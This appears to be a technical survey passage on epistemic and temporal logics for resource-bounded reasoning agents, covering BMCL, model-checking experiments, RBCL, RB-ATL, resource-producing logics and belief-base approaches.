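The axiom φ → EXφ means that whatever is true now is also true in some next state. It is sound only for formulas that don't refer to the past, a restriction the paper leaves out. Such formulas stay true if all the agents choose Null, but "this is the starting state", which BMCL can express with its past operators, is true at the start and false ever after.

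The journal version, *Verifying time, memory and communication bounds in systems of reasoning agents* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2009), avoids this problem by using BMCL-CTL, a logic without past operators. It counts messages with a formula *c_i* = *n*, which means that agent *i* has copied *n* clauses so far. Because every state includes this count, the logic no longer has to distinguish copied clauses from others, so one belief operator is enough. The temporal part is CTL, a simpler branching-time logic that standard model checkers accept.

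### A proof by two agents

The running example uses all four clauses that contain A₁ or its negation and A₂ or its negation. They cannot all be true, so an agent should be able to derive ∅. In the following proof, two agents have two memory cells each, and both have all four premises.

| Configuration | Agent 1's action | Agent 1's memory | Agent 2's action | Agent 2's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
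| 1 | none | empty | none | empty |
| 2 | Read | A₁ ∨ A₂ | Read | A₁ ∨ ¬A₂ |
| 3 | Read | A₁ ∨ A₂, ¬A₁ ∨ A₂ | Read | A₁ ∨ ¬A₂, ¬A₁ ∨ ¬A₂ |
| 4 | Resolve | A₁ ∨ A₂, A₂ | Resolve | A₁ ∨ ¬A₂, ¬A₂ |
| 5 | Read | A₁ ∨ ¬A₂, A₂ | Copy | A₂, ¬A₂ |
| 6 | Resolve | A₁, A₂ | Resolve | A₂, ∅ |

Each agent reads two premises in its first two actions. Agent 1 then resolves its pair to get A₂, while agent 2 resolves its pair to get ¬A₂. In the next transition, agent 2 copies A₂ over a clause it no longer needs, and in the last it resolves A₂ with ¬A₂ to reach the contradiction. Agent 1's last two actions contribute nothing, and it could have chosen Null both times.

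In BMCL one can state the result as

start → EX⁵ B₂ ∅

which means that some sequence of five transitions from the starting state leads to a state where agent 2 has the empty clause. Alechina and colleagues report the time for this proof as 6 because they count the starting configuration.

Their formula gives each agent only the two premises it needs, and allows agent 2 one message and agent 1 none. Agent 2's printed premises mistakenly list {p₁, ¬p₂} twice, and the second should be {¬p₁, ¬p₂}. As printed, all the premises are true when p₁ and p₂ are both true, so no agent could derive a contradiction from them.

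### What the model checker found

Proving such formulas by hand is laborious, so Alechina and colleagues encoded the agents for Mocha, an existing model checker. They represented each memory cell by two strings of bits, one for the positive literals in its clause and one for the negative ones. To find a proof, one can use Mocha to check the claim that the agents never derive ∅. If they can derive it, Mocha returns a run of the system as a counterexample, and that run is the proof.

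The results for the four-clause problem include the following. Times again count the starting configuration.

| Agents and premises | Memory cells | Messages | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all four | 3 | none | 8 |
| Two agents, each with all four | 2 and 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Two agents, each with all four | 3 and 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Two agents, each with all four | 2 and 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Two agents, premises divided | 2 and 2 | 3 | 7 |
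| Two agents, premises divided | 3 and 1 | 1 | 8 |

A single agent needs three memory cells to find a proof, and a fourth doesn't make the proof shorter. Two agents with two cells each can find a proof only if one sends the other a message, because without communication each is a single agent with too little memory.

When the second agent has only one cell, it cannot infer anything, but it can store a clause for the first. It copies A₂ so that the first agent can use both its cells to derive ¬A₂, and the first agent then copies A₂ back. This proof takes longer than any other in the table, though the two agents together have as many cells as the single agent. With any less combined memory, they could not complete the proof however many messages they exchanged.

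The agents need more resources when the premises are divided between them, and how much more depends on which agent holds which premises. In the experiment with two memory cells each, one agent had A₁ ∨ A₂ and ¬A₁ ∨ ¬A₂, and the other had ¬A₁ ∨ A₂ and A₁ ∨ ¬A₂. Neither agent can make progress alone, because resolving its two premises gives only a tautology such as A₂ ∨ ¬A₂. They can solve the problem if each first copies a premise from the other and derives a literal, and one then copies the other's literal. This takes three messages and a time of 7. The division in the EX⁵ formula also gives each agent two premises, but each pair resolves to a useful clause, so one message and a time of 6 are enough. A designer who can choose where to store information could therefore save two messages without adding memory.

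The last row of the table cannot describe the same division of premises. An agent with one cell infers nothing, so its partner would have to find the contradiction from its own two premises and one copied premise, which is impossible because any three of the four clauses are consistent. Alechina and colleagues explain that the agent copies "the clause it lacks", which fits a system where one agent starts with three premises and the other with the fourth.

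They also tried the three-variable version, with eight clauses. A single agent needs four cells and a time of 16. Two agents, with two cells each, need a time of 13 and four messages.

### Rule-based agents

Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2009), in *Verifying time and communication costs of rule-based reasoners*, applied the method to agents that fire if-then rules. Their logic, LCRB, limits messages but not memory, and they proved it sound and complete. Their test problem is a tree of rules. With eight starting facts, A₁ to A₈, each neighbouring pair yields a B, each pair of Bs yields a C, and the two Cs yield the goal. One agent needs seven steps, one for each rule. (Here a step is a transition, so the starting state does not count.)

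Two agents who start with four neighbouring facts each can reach the goal in five steps with one message. If one has the odd-numbered facts and the other the even-numbered ones, neither can fire a rule until it has copied a fact from the other. They then need 11 steps with four messages, or seven steps with five. An extra message saves more time with sixteen facts, where allowing a ninth cuts the time from 23 steps to 13. A designer would be unlikely to guess these differences from the rules.

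### Why the examples are so small

Eight clauses may be too few to represent a real knowledge base. Rakib addressed this problem in his thesis, which Alechina and Logan supervised. He found that Mocha could not check the four-variable resolution problem in a reasonable time, even for one agent. NuSMV, another model checker, did no better.

Rakib blames the difficulty on the branching factor, the number of different states that can come next, more than on the total number of states. The four-variable problem has about 25.6 million reachable states, whereas NuSMV took less than a second to check a model of Space Shuttle guidance software with about 2 × 10¹⁴. The branching factor is high because an agent may be able to read any of 16 premises or resolve several pairs of clauses, and it can put the result in any of five cells. Adding agents raises it further, because they act simultaneously and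 their choices multiply. These model checkers represent whole sets of states as graphs, which stay small when the states follow a regular pattern. For the four-variable problem, the graph grew to more than 35 million nodes by the sixth round of the search, and the check failed.

Rakib proposes two ways to reduce the number of choices. One is to give each agent a reasoning strategy, much like the conflict resolution strategies in TRL(CLIPS). For example, the designer can rank the rules or make the agent prefer rules that match its newest facts. The model checker then needs to follow only the rule firings that the strategy permits.

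The other is to replace some agents with abstract specifications, which describe only when an agent sends messages. For instance, the formula

G(B₂ Ask(1, 2, Q) → X^≤4 B₂ Tell(2, 1, Q))

states that whenever agent 1 has asked agent 2 about Q, agent 2 replies within four steps. The model checker can then ignore how agent 2 works out its answer. This suits a designer who relies on someone else's service and knows only its guaranteed response time.

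If such guarantees are correct and the simplified system always meets a deadline, so does the real one. Rakib makes the stronger claim that a property holds in the simplified system exactly when it holds in the real one, but this can fail when a guarantee is correct but loose. Suppose agent 2 always replies in two steps, but its specification guarantees only a reply within four. The check may then fail for a deadline that the real system would meet.

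Rakib built both ideas into a tool called TVRBA, which translates a description of rule-based agents into input for the Maude model checker. TVRBA took one second on the tree problem with one agent and 128 starting facts, which had taken Mocha 6,472 seconds. It could also handle 2,048 facts, a derivation of 2,047 steps, in under four hours. The comparison somewhat favours TVRBA, because Mocha had to consider every order in which the rules could fire, while TVRBA's agent followed a fixed ranking. But a designer who has already chosen a strategy needs to know only how an agent behaves with that strategy.

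The tool remained fast on this problem with several agents. Two agents with 128 facts reached the goal in 115 steps with two messages, and the check took 7 seconds. Three agents took 103 steps with four messages, and the check took 18 seconds.

The other two case studies look more like applications. In one, an agent plans journeys on the London Underground and asks an abstract agent whether engineering works have closed the route. Every user gets an answer within 21 steps when there are two users, and within 33 when there are five. Checking this on a network of only six stations took 39 seconds for two users and 530 for five. In the other, a health centre's program receives alarms from patients' homes. Rakib verified that if there is a medium-level alarm and both the doctor and the nurse reply that they are busy, the program contacts the emergency operator within three steps. The check took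 72 seconds for one patient and 165 for two.

These results are reasonable evidence that designers can verify response times for rule-based systems of modest size. The evidence for memory is much weaker, because none of the case studies limits it. As future work, Rakib suggests extending the tool to resolution agents with bounded memory, with strategies such as resolving the shortest clauses first and overwriting the oldest. The largest problem checked in the thesis for all three resources together has eight clauses.

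## 2008 to 2026: reasoning about other agents and about limited resources for action

In BMCL and related logics, the agents reason about the world, and only an outside observer reasons about what the agents believe. But an agent that relies on another agent to work something out may also have to predict what that agent believes.

### Predicting another agent's beliefs

Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2009) extended BMCL in *Reasoning about other agents' beliefs under bounded resources* so that agents can have beliefs about each other's beliefs. They had presented the work at a workshop in Sydney in 2008. The model keeps BMCL's limits on memory and messages, and also limits how deeply beliefs can nest, as in "agent 2 believes that agent 3 believes *p*". When agent 1 copies a clause from agent 2, it now comes to believe that agent 2 believes the clause.

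The most important new action is Other's Resolution. If agent 1 believes that agent 2 believes two clauses, and these resolve to a third, agent 1 can conclude that agent 2 will believe the third at the next moment. An agent that believes a clause can also come to believe that it believes it. Agents cannot do the same for beliefs they lack, because an agent that noticed α missing from its memory might conclude "I do not believe α", then derive α from its other beliefs and contradict itself. Alechina and colleagues proved the resulting logic, ERBL, sound and complete.

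These rules can lead to a false prediction. In a small example, each agent has two memory cells. Agent 2's cells hold *p* ∨ *q* and ¬*p* ∨ *q*. Agent 1 has copied these, so its cells hold B₂(*p* ∨ *q*) and B₂(¬*p* ∨ *q*). Agent 1 uses Other's Resolution to replace its first belief with B₂*q*. In the same transition, agent 2 reads an unrelated premise *r* into the cell that held *p* ∨ *q*. Agent 2 has not derived *q*, so agent 1's new belief is false.

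If agent 2 had resolved its two clauses instead, agent 1 would have been right, but perhaps only briefly, because agent 2 could overwrite *q* in the next transition and agent 1 would still believe B₂*q*. The mistake arises because agent 1 stores the belief that agent 2 believes *q*, when agent 2's two clauses show only that agent 2 *may* believe *q* next.

Alechina and Logan later showed that when agents have bounded memory and computational resources, nothing guarantees correct ascription, even in the limit. An agent that never forgets and eventually draws every inference would derive *q* and keep it, so a premature ascription of B₂*q* would come true. But an agent with two memory cells may never draw the inference, or may repeatedly derive *q* and overwrite it.

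They also found that an agent's ascriptions are correct in the limit if it knows the other agent's reasoning strategy, which can take the form of preferences among formulas. For example, suppose agent 2 ranks all clauses, always adds the best one available and overwrites a clause only with a better one. Since there are finitely many clauses, its memory can improve only finitely many times before it stops changing. Agent 1 can work out the final contents if it knows the ranking and agent 2's premises and starting memory. Agent 1 may lag behind while agent 2 is still reasoning, because its own calculations take time, but it can catch up once agent 2's memory stops changing.

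This remedy is demanding for the predicting agent. In the 2009 model every agent has the same amount of memory, so an agent that kept track of everything in a colleague's full memory would have no room for anything else. Knowing the colleague's strategy is realistic when one designer has built both agents, but much less so when the colleague is a stranger's program or a person. Chalupsky and Shapiro had considered the harder case in *Reasoning about Incomplete Agents* (1996). They wanted an artificial agent called Cassie to converse with people, who do not believe all the consequences of their beliefs. They expected some of Cassie's beliefs about other agents to be wrong, so they required Cassie to be able to revise them. Revision seems the more practical approach for agents that cannot inspect each other's programs.

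### Putting the bound into the formula

Actions in the world also use up resources, such as money, fuel or battery charge. Nguyen (2011), in *Reasoning about Resource-bounded Multi-agent Systems*, gives two reasons why BMCL's approach does not extend well to these resources. BMCL records each agent's use of resources in the state, so situations that differ only in the resources used count as different states, and the transition system grows into a tree. BMCL also builds on CTL, which can describe what might happen to the whole system but not what one agent or group can bring about.

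Marc Pauly's Coalition Logic describes what groups of agents can achieve. In it, [*C*]φ means that the agents in group *C* can act so that φ is true next, whatever everyone else does. In *A Logic for Coalitions with Bounded Resources* (2009), Alechina, Logan and colleagues specified the resources each action uses and added a resource bound to the operator. They gave a sound and complete proof system for the resulting logic, Resource-Bounded Coalition Logic (RBCL). The journal version, *Logic for coalitions with bounded resources* (2010), adds a model-checking algorithm and a procedure for deciding whether a formula is satisfiable.

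An RBCL bound *b* is a list of numbers, one for each resource. For any group *C* with at least one member, the operator has this truth condition:

*M*, *s* ⊨ [*C*^*b*]φ if and only if *C* has a strategy such that every run that follows it from *s* reaches a φ-state after one or more steps, at a cost to *C* of at most *b*

The agents outside *C* can do anything, whatever resources their actions use. The modeller chooses how to combine the amounts used by several actions. Two simultaneous actions take one unit of time together, while two successive ones take two. For memory, a sequence of actions needs only as much as the step that uses the most. Every action, including doing nothing, must take exactly one unit of time. This is a significant restriction, and many of the proofs depend on it.

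Alechina and colleagues apply the operator to the two-agent proof of ∅ from the previous section:

[{1, 2}^(4, 1, 5)] B₂∅

This means that the two agents can get agent 2 to derive ∅ with four memory cells, one message and five steps. To ask whether three cells would be enough, one changes the 4 to a 3, whereas in BMCL one has to change the axioms.

However, the single figure for memory can mislead, because RBCL counts an agent that does nothing as using no memory, even if its cells are full. The figure of four suggests adding up the two agents' memory at each step and taking the largest total. But if agent 1 fills two cells and then rests while agent 2 fills two, that total is only two, although the agents end up holding four clauses. A modeller can avoid this problem by counting each agent's memory as a separate resource.

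RBCL also applies to resources unrelated to reasoning. In a game from Michael Wooldridge and Paul Dunne, a goal *g*₁ requires three units of one resource and two of another. Agent 1 has two units of the first resource and none of the second, while agent 3 has one unit of the first and two of the second. Neither can achieve the goal alone, but together they have exactly enough, so [{1, 3}^(3, 2)] *g*₁ is true.

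RBCL can express that a group can reach a goal, but not that it can keep some condition true along the way. *Resource-bounded alternating-time temporal logic* (2010) makes this expressible by adding resource bounds to ATL, a logic of what groups can achieve over time. The resulting logic, RB-ATL, can express that a group has a strategy that uses resources within a bound *b* and keeps φ true until ψ is true, or keeps φ true forever. RB-ATL also has a sound and complete proof system. Model checking takes time polynomial in the size of the transition system and the formula, but exponential in the number of resource types. With a single type, such as energy, model checking is no harder than for ordinary ATL.

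*Reasoning about Resource-bounded Agents* (Alechina, 2015) describes the use of RB-ATL, with one resource, to analyse a network of battery-powered sensors running the LEACH communication protocol. Model checking showed that with 80 units of energy, the node closest to the base could complete 11 iterations of the protocol, a network life of 33 days, but not 13 iterations, or 39 days. This result is more practical than any for agents with bounded memory, although it concerns a single small network configuration.

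### When actions produce resources

In RBCL and RB-ATL, actions can only use up resources, but real agents can also gain them, for example by recharging a battery or earning money. In 2010 Bulling and Farwer, in *On the (Un-)Decidability of Model Checking Resource-Bounded Agents*, introduced a logic in which actions can both consume and produce resources. Later papers call it Resource Agent Logic, or RAL. One of its operators gives the agents a fresh supply of resources, and another makes them continue with whatever they have left. Opponents' resources can also be limited.

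Bulling and Farwer proved that model checking is undecidable in most versions of this logic. If actions only consume resources, a finite supply can run down in only finitely many ways. But if actions also produce resources, an agent's holdings can grow without limit, so even a small diagram of states represents infinitely many situations. The decidable versions were essentially limited to single agents or allowed each run to produce only a fixed finite amount.

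Alechina, Logan and others then looked for restrictions that would make the problem decidable again. The results depend heavily on whether agents always have an idle action that neither uses nor produces anything. Alechina's 2015 summary gives the following picture for infinite runs:

| Restriction on the formulas | Without a free idle action | With one |
|---|---|---|
| None | undecidable | undecidable |
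| Every nested strategy starts with fresh resources | undecidable | undecidable |
| Opponents have no resource limits | undecidable | undecidable |
| Fresh resources, and no limits on opponents | undecidable | decidable |
| No limits on opponents, and no negated claims about ability | undecidable | decidable |

In *The virtues of idleness* (2017), Alechina, Bulling and colleagues explain why the idle action helps. Suppose a group can reach its goal with its last unit of fuel. If its members can then idle forever, the checker only has to find a finite plan that reaches the goal within the bound. Without an idle action, they must keep acting after they succeed, so the checker also has to determine whether their resources let them do so forever. The idle action also ensures that a group never loses an ability by gaining members, since the new members can idle.

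The last row of the table is the most useful, because it lets resources carry over from one strategy to the next. Alechina and colleagues generalised this fragment in 2017. They give the example of rescue robots that must get safely to a position from which they can carry out a rescue while staying in sight of the base. With *A* for the robots and η for their initial charge, one can write this as

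⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩^η (safe U ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩^↓ (visual U rescue))

where U means "until" and the arrow means that the robots must manage with their remaining charge. A logic that gave them fresh batteries at the second stage could approve a plan that leaves them stranded. One cannot simply insert the right figure for the second stage either, because the charge left depends on how the robots got there.

In 2014, Alechina and others proved that model checking is decidable for RB±ATL, a version of RB-ATL in which actions can also produce resources. But the problem is EXPSPACE-hard, so it can require an exponential amount of memory. With one type of resource, it is in PSPACE, and they implemented a checker for that case.

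RB±ATL also lets a group pool its resources. If one agent consumes ten units while another produces ten, their joint action uses no net resources. Alechina points out that this is unnatural for sensor networks, where charging one node's battery does not power another. A model checker could therefore accept a plan in which a node keeps transmitting with a flat battery. As future work, Alechina proposed letting the modeller choose whether agents share resources.

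### Belief bases and implicit belief

Emiliano Lorini also starts from stored formulas, but keeps implicit belief, which Alechina and colleagues had deliberately dropped. In Lorini's *In Praise of Belief Bases* (2018), agent *i* explicitly believes α when α is in its belief base, the same kind of lookup as in Alechina and Logan's account. An agent implicitly believes whatever follows from its base together with the common ground, the information that all the agents take for granted.

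Lorini defines implicit belief in terms of alternatives, as in possible-worlds semantics, but computes the alternatives from the base. Each alternative specifies every agent's base and the basic facts, and an agent considers an alternative possible if everything in the agent's own base is true there. For example, agent 1's base contains *p* and "agent 2 explicitly believes *p*", agent 2's base contains *p*, and the common ground includes *p* → *q*. Both agents then implicitly believe *q*, and agent 1 implicitly believes that agent 2 implicitly believes it. Neither explicitly believes *q*.

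This answers Alechina and Logan's objection that programs do not contain accessibility relations, because the relation now comes from formulas the program stores. Agent 1 can also draw a safer conclusion in the earlier illustration. From agent 2's two clauses, it would implicitly believe that agent 2 implicitly believes *q*. This is true as long as agent 2 keeps both clauses, even if it never resolves them, but agent 1 would still be wrong once agent 2 overwrote one of them.

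Implicit belief is logically omniscient by design, so an engineer cannot use it to work out when an agent will reach a conclusion. It also works poorly for the agent with two disagreeing thermometers, which implicitly believes everything because no alternative makes both readings true. Lorini's proof system covers only models that exclude such agents.

de Lima, Lorini and colleagues (2025), in *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes*, extended belief bases to motivation. Their logic has operators for implicit belief and for two kinds each of attraction and repulsion, from which they define attitudes such as preference, indifference and ambivalence. They also wrote a model-checking algorithm that runs in polynomial space. Alechina and Logan had wanted operators for both beliefs and goals whose meaning comes from the agent's actual state, and this work extends that aim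 to a wider range of attitudes.

Lakemeyer and Levesque (2026) challenge Alechina and Logan's case against possible worlds more directly in *A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds*. Their agent has levels of belief, which correspond to increasing amounts of reasoning. They allow worlds that support both the truth and the falsity of a proposition. If a world supports both for *p*, and *q* is false there, it supports the truth of both *p* ∨ *q* and ¬*p* ∨ *q*. An agent that considers such a world possible can believe both clauses at level 0 without believing *q*. The next level rules that world out, and the agent believes *q*.

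In general, level *k* corresponds exactly to *k* rounds of resolution. For any fixed *k*, an algorithm can compute the agent's beliefs in time polynomial in the size of its knowledge base if each sentence is small. Possible worlds can therefore represent bounded inference. The levels also allow the kind of introspection that Alechina and colleagues left out in 2009. An agent can believe *q* at level 1 and, without contradiction, correctly believe that it did not believe *q* at level 0.

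But these levels measure a different resource from BMCL's steps. In a single round, Lakemeyer and Levesque's agent resolves every possible pair of clauses and keeps all the results, which can roughly square the number of clauses. BMCL's agents draw one inference at a time and may have to overwrite something to store the result. Lakemeyer and Levesque's agent also reasons only about the world and its own beliefs, so it never has to guess what another agent has derived or forgotten.
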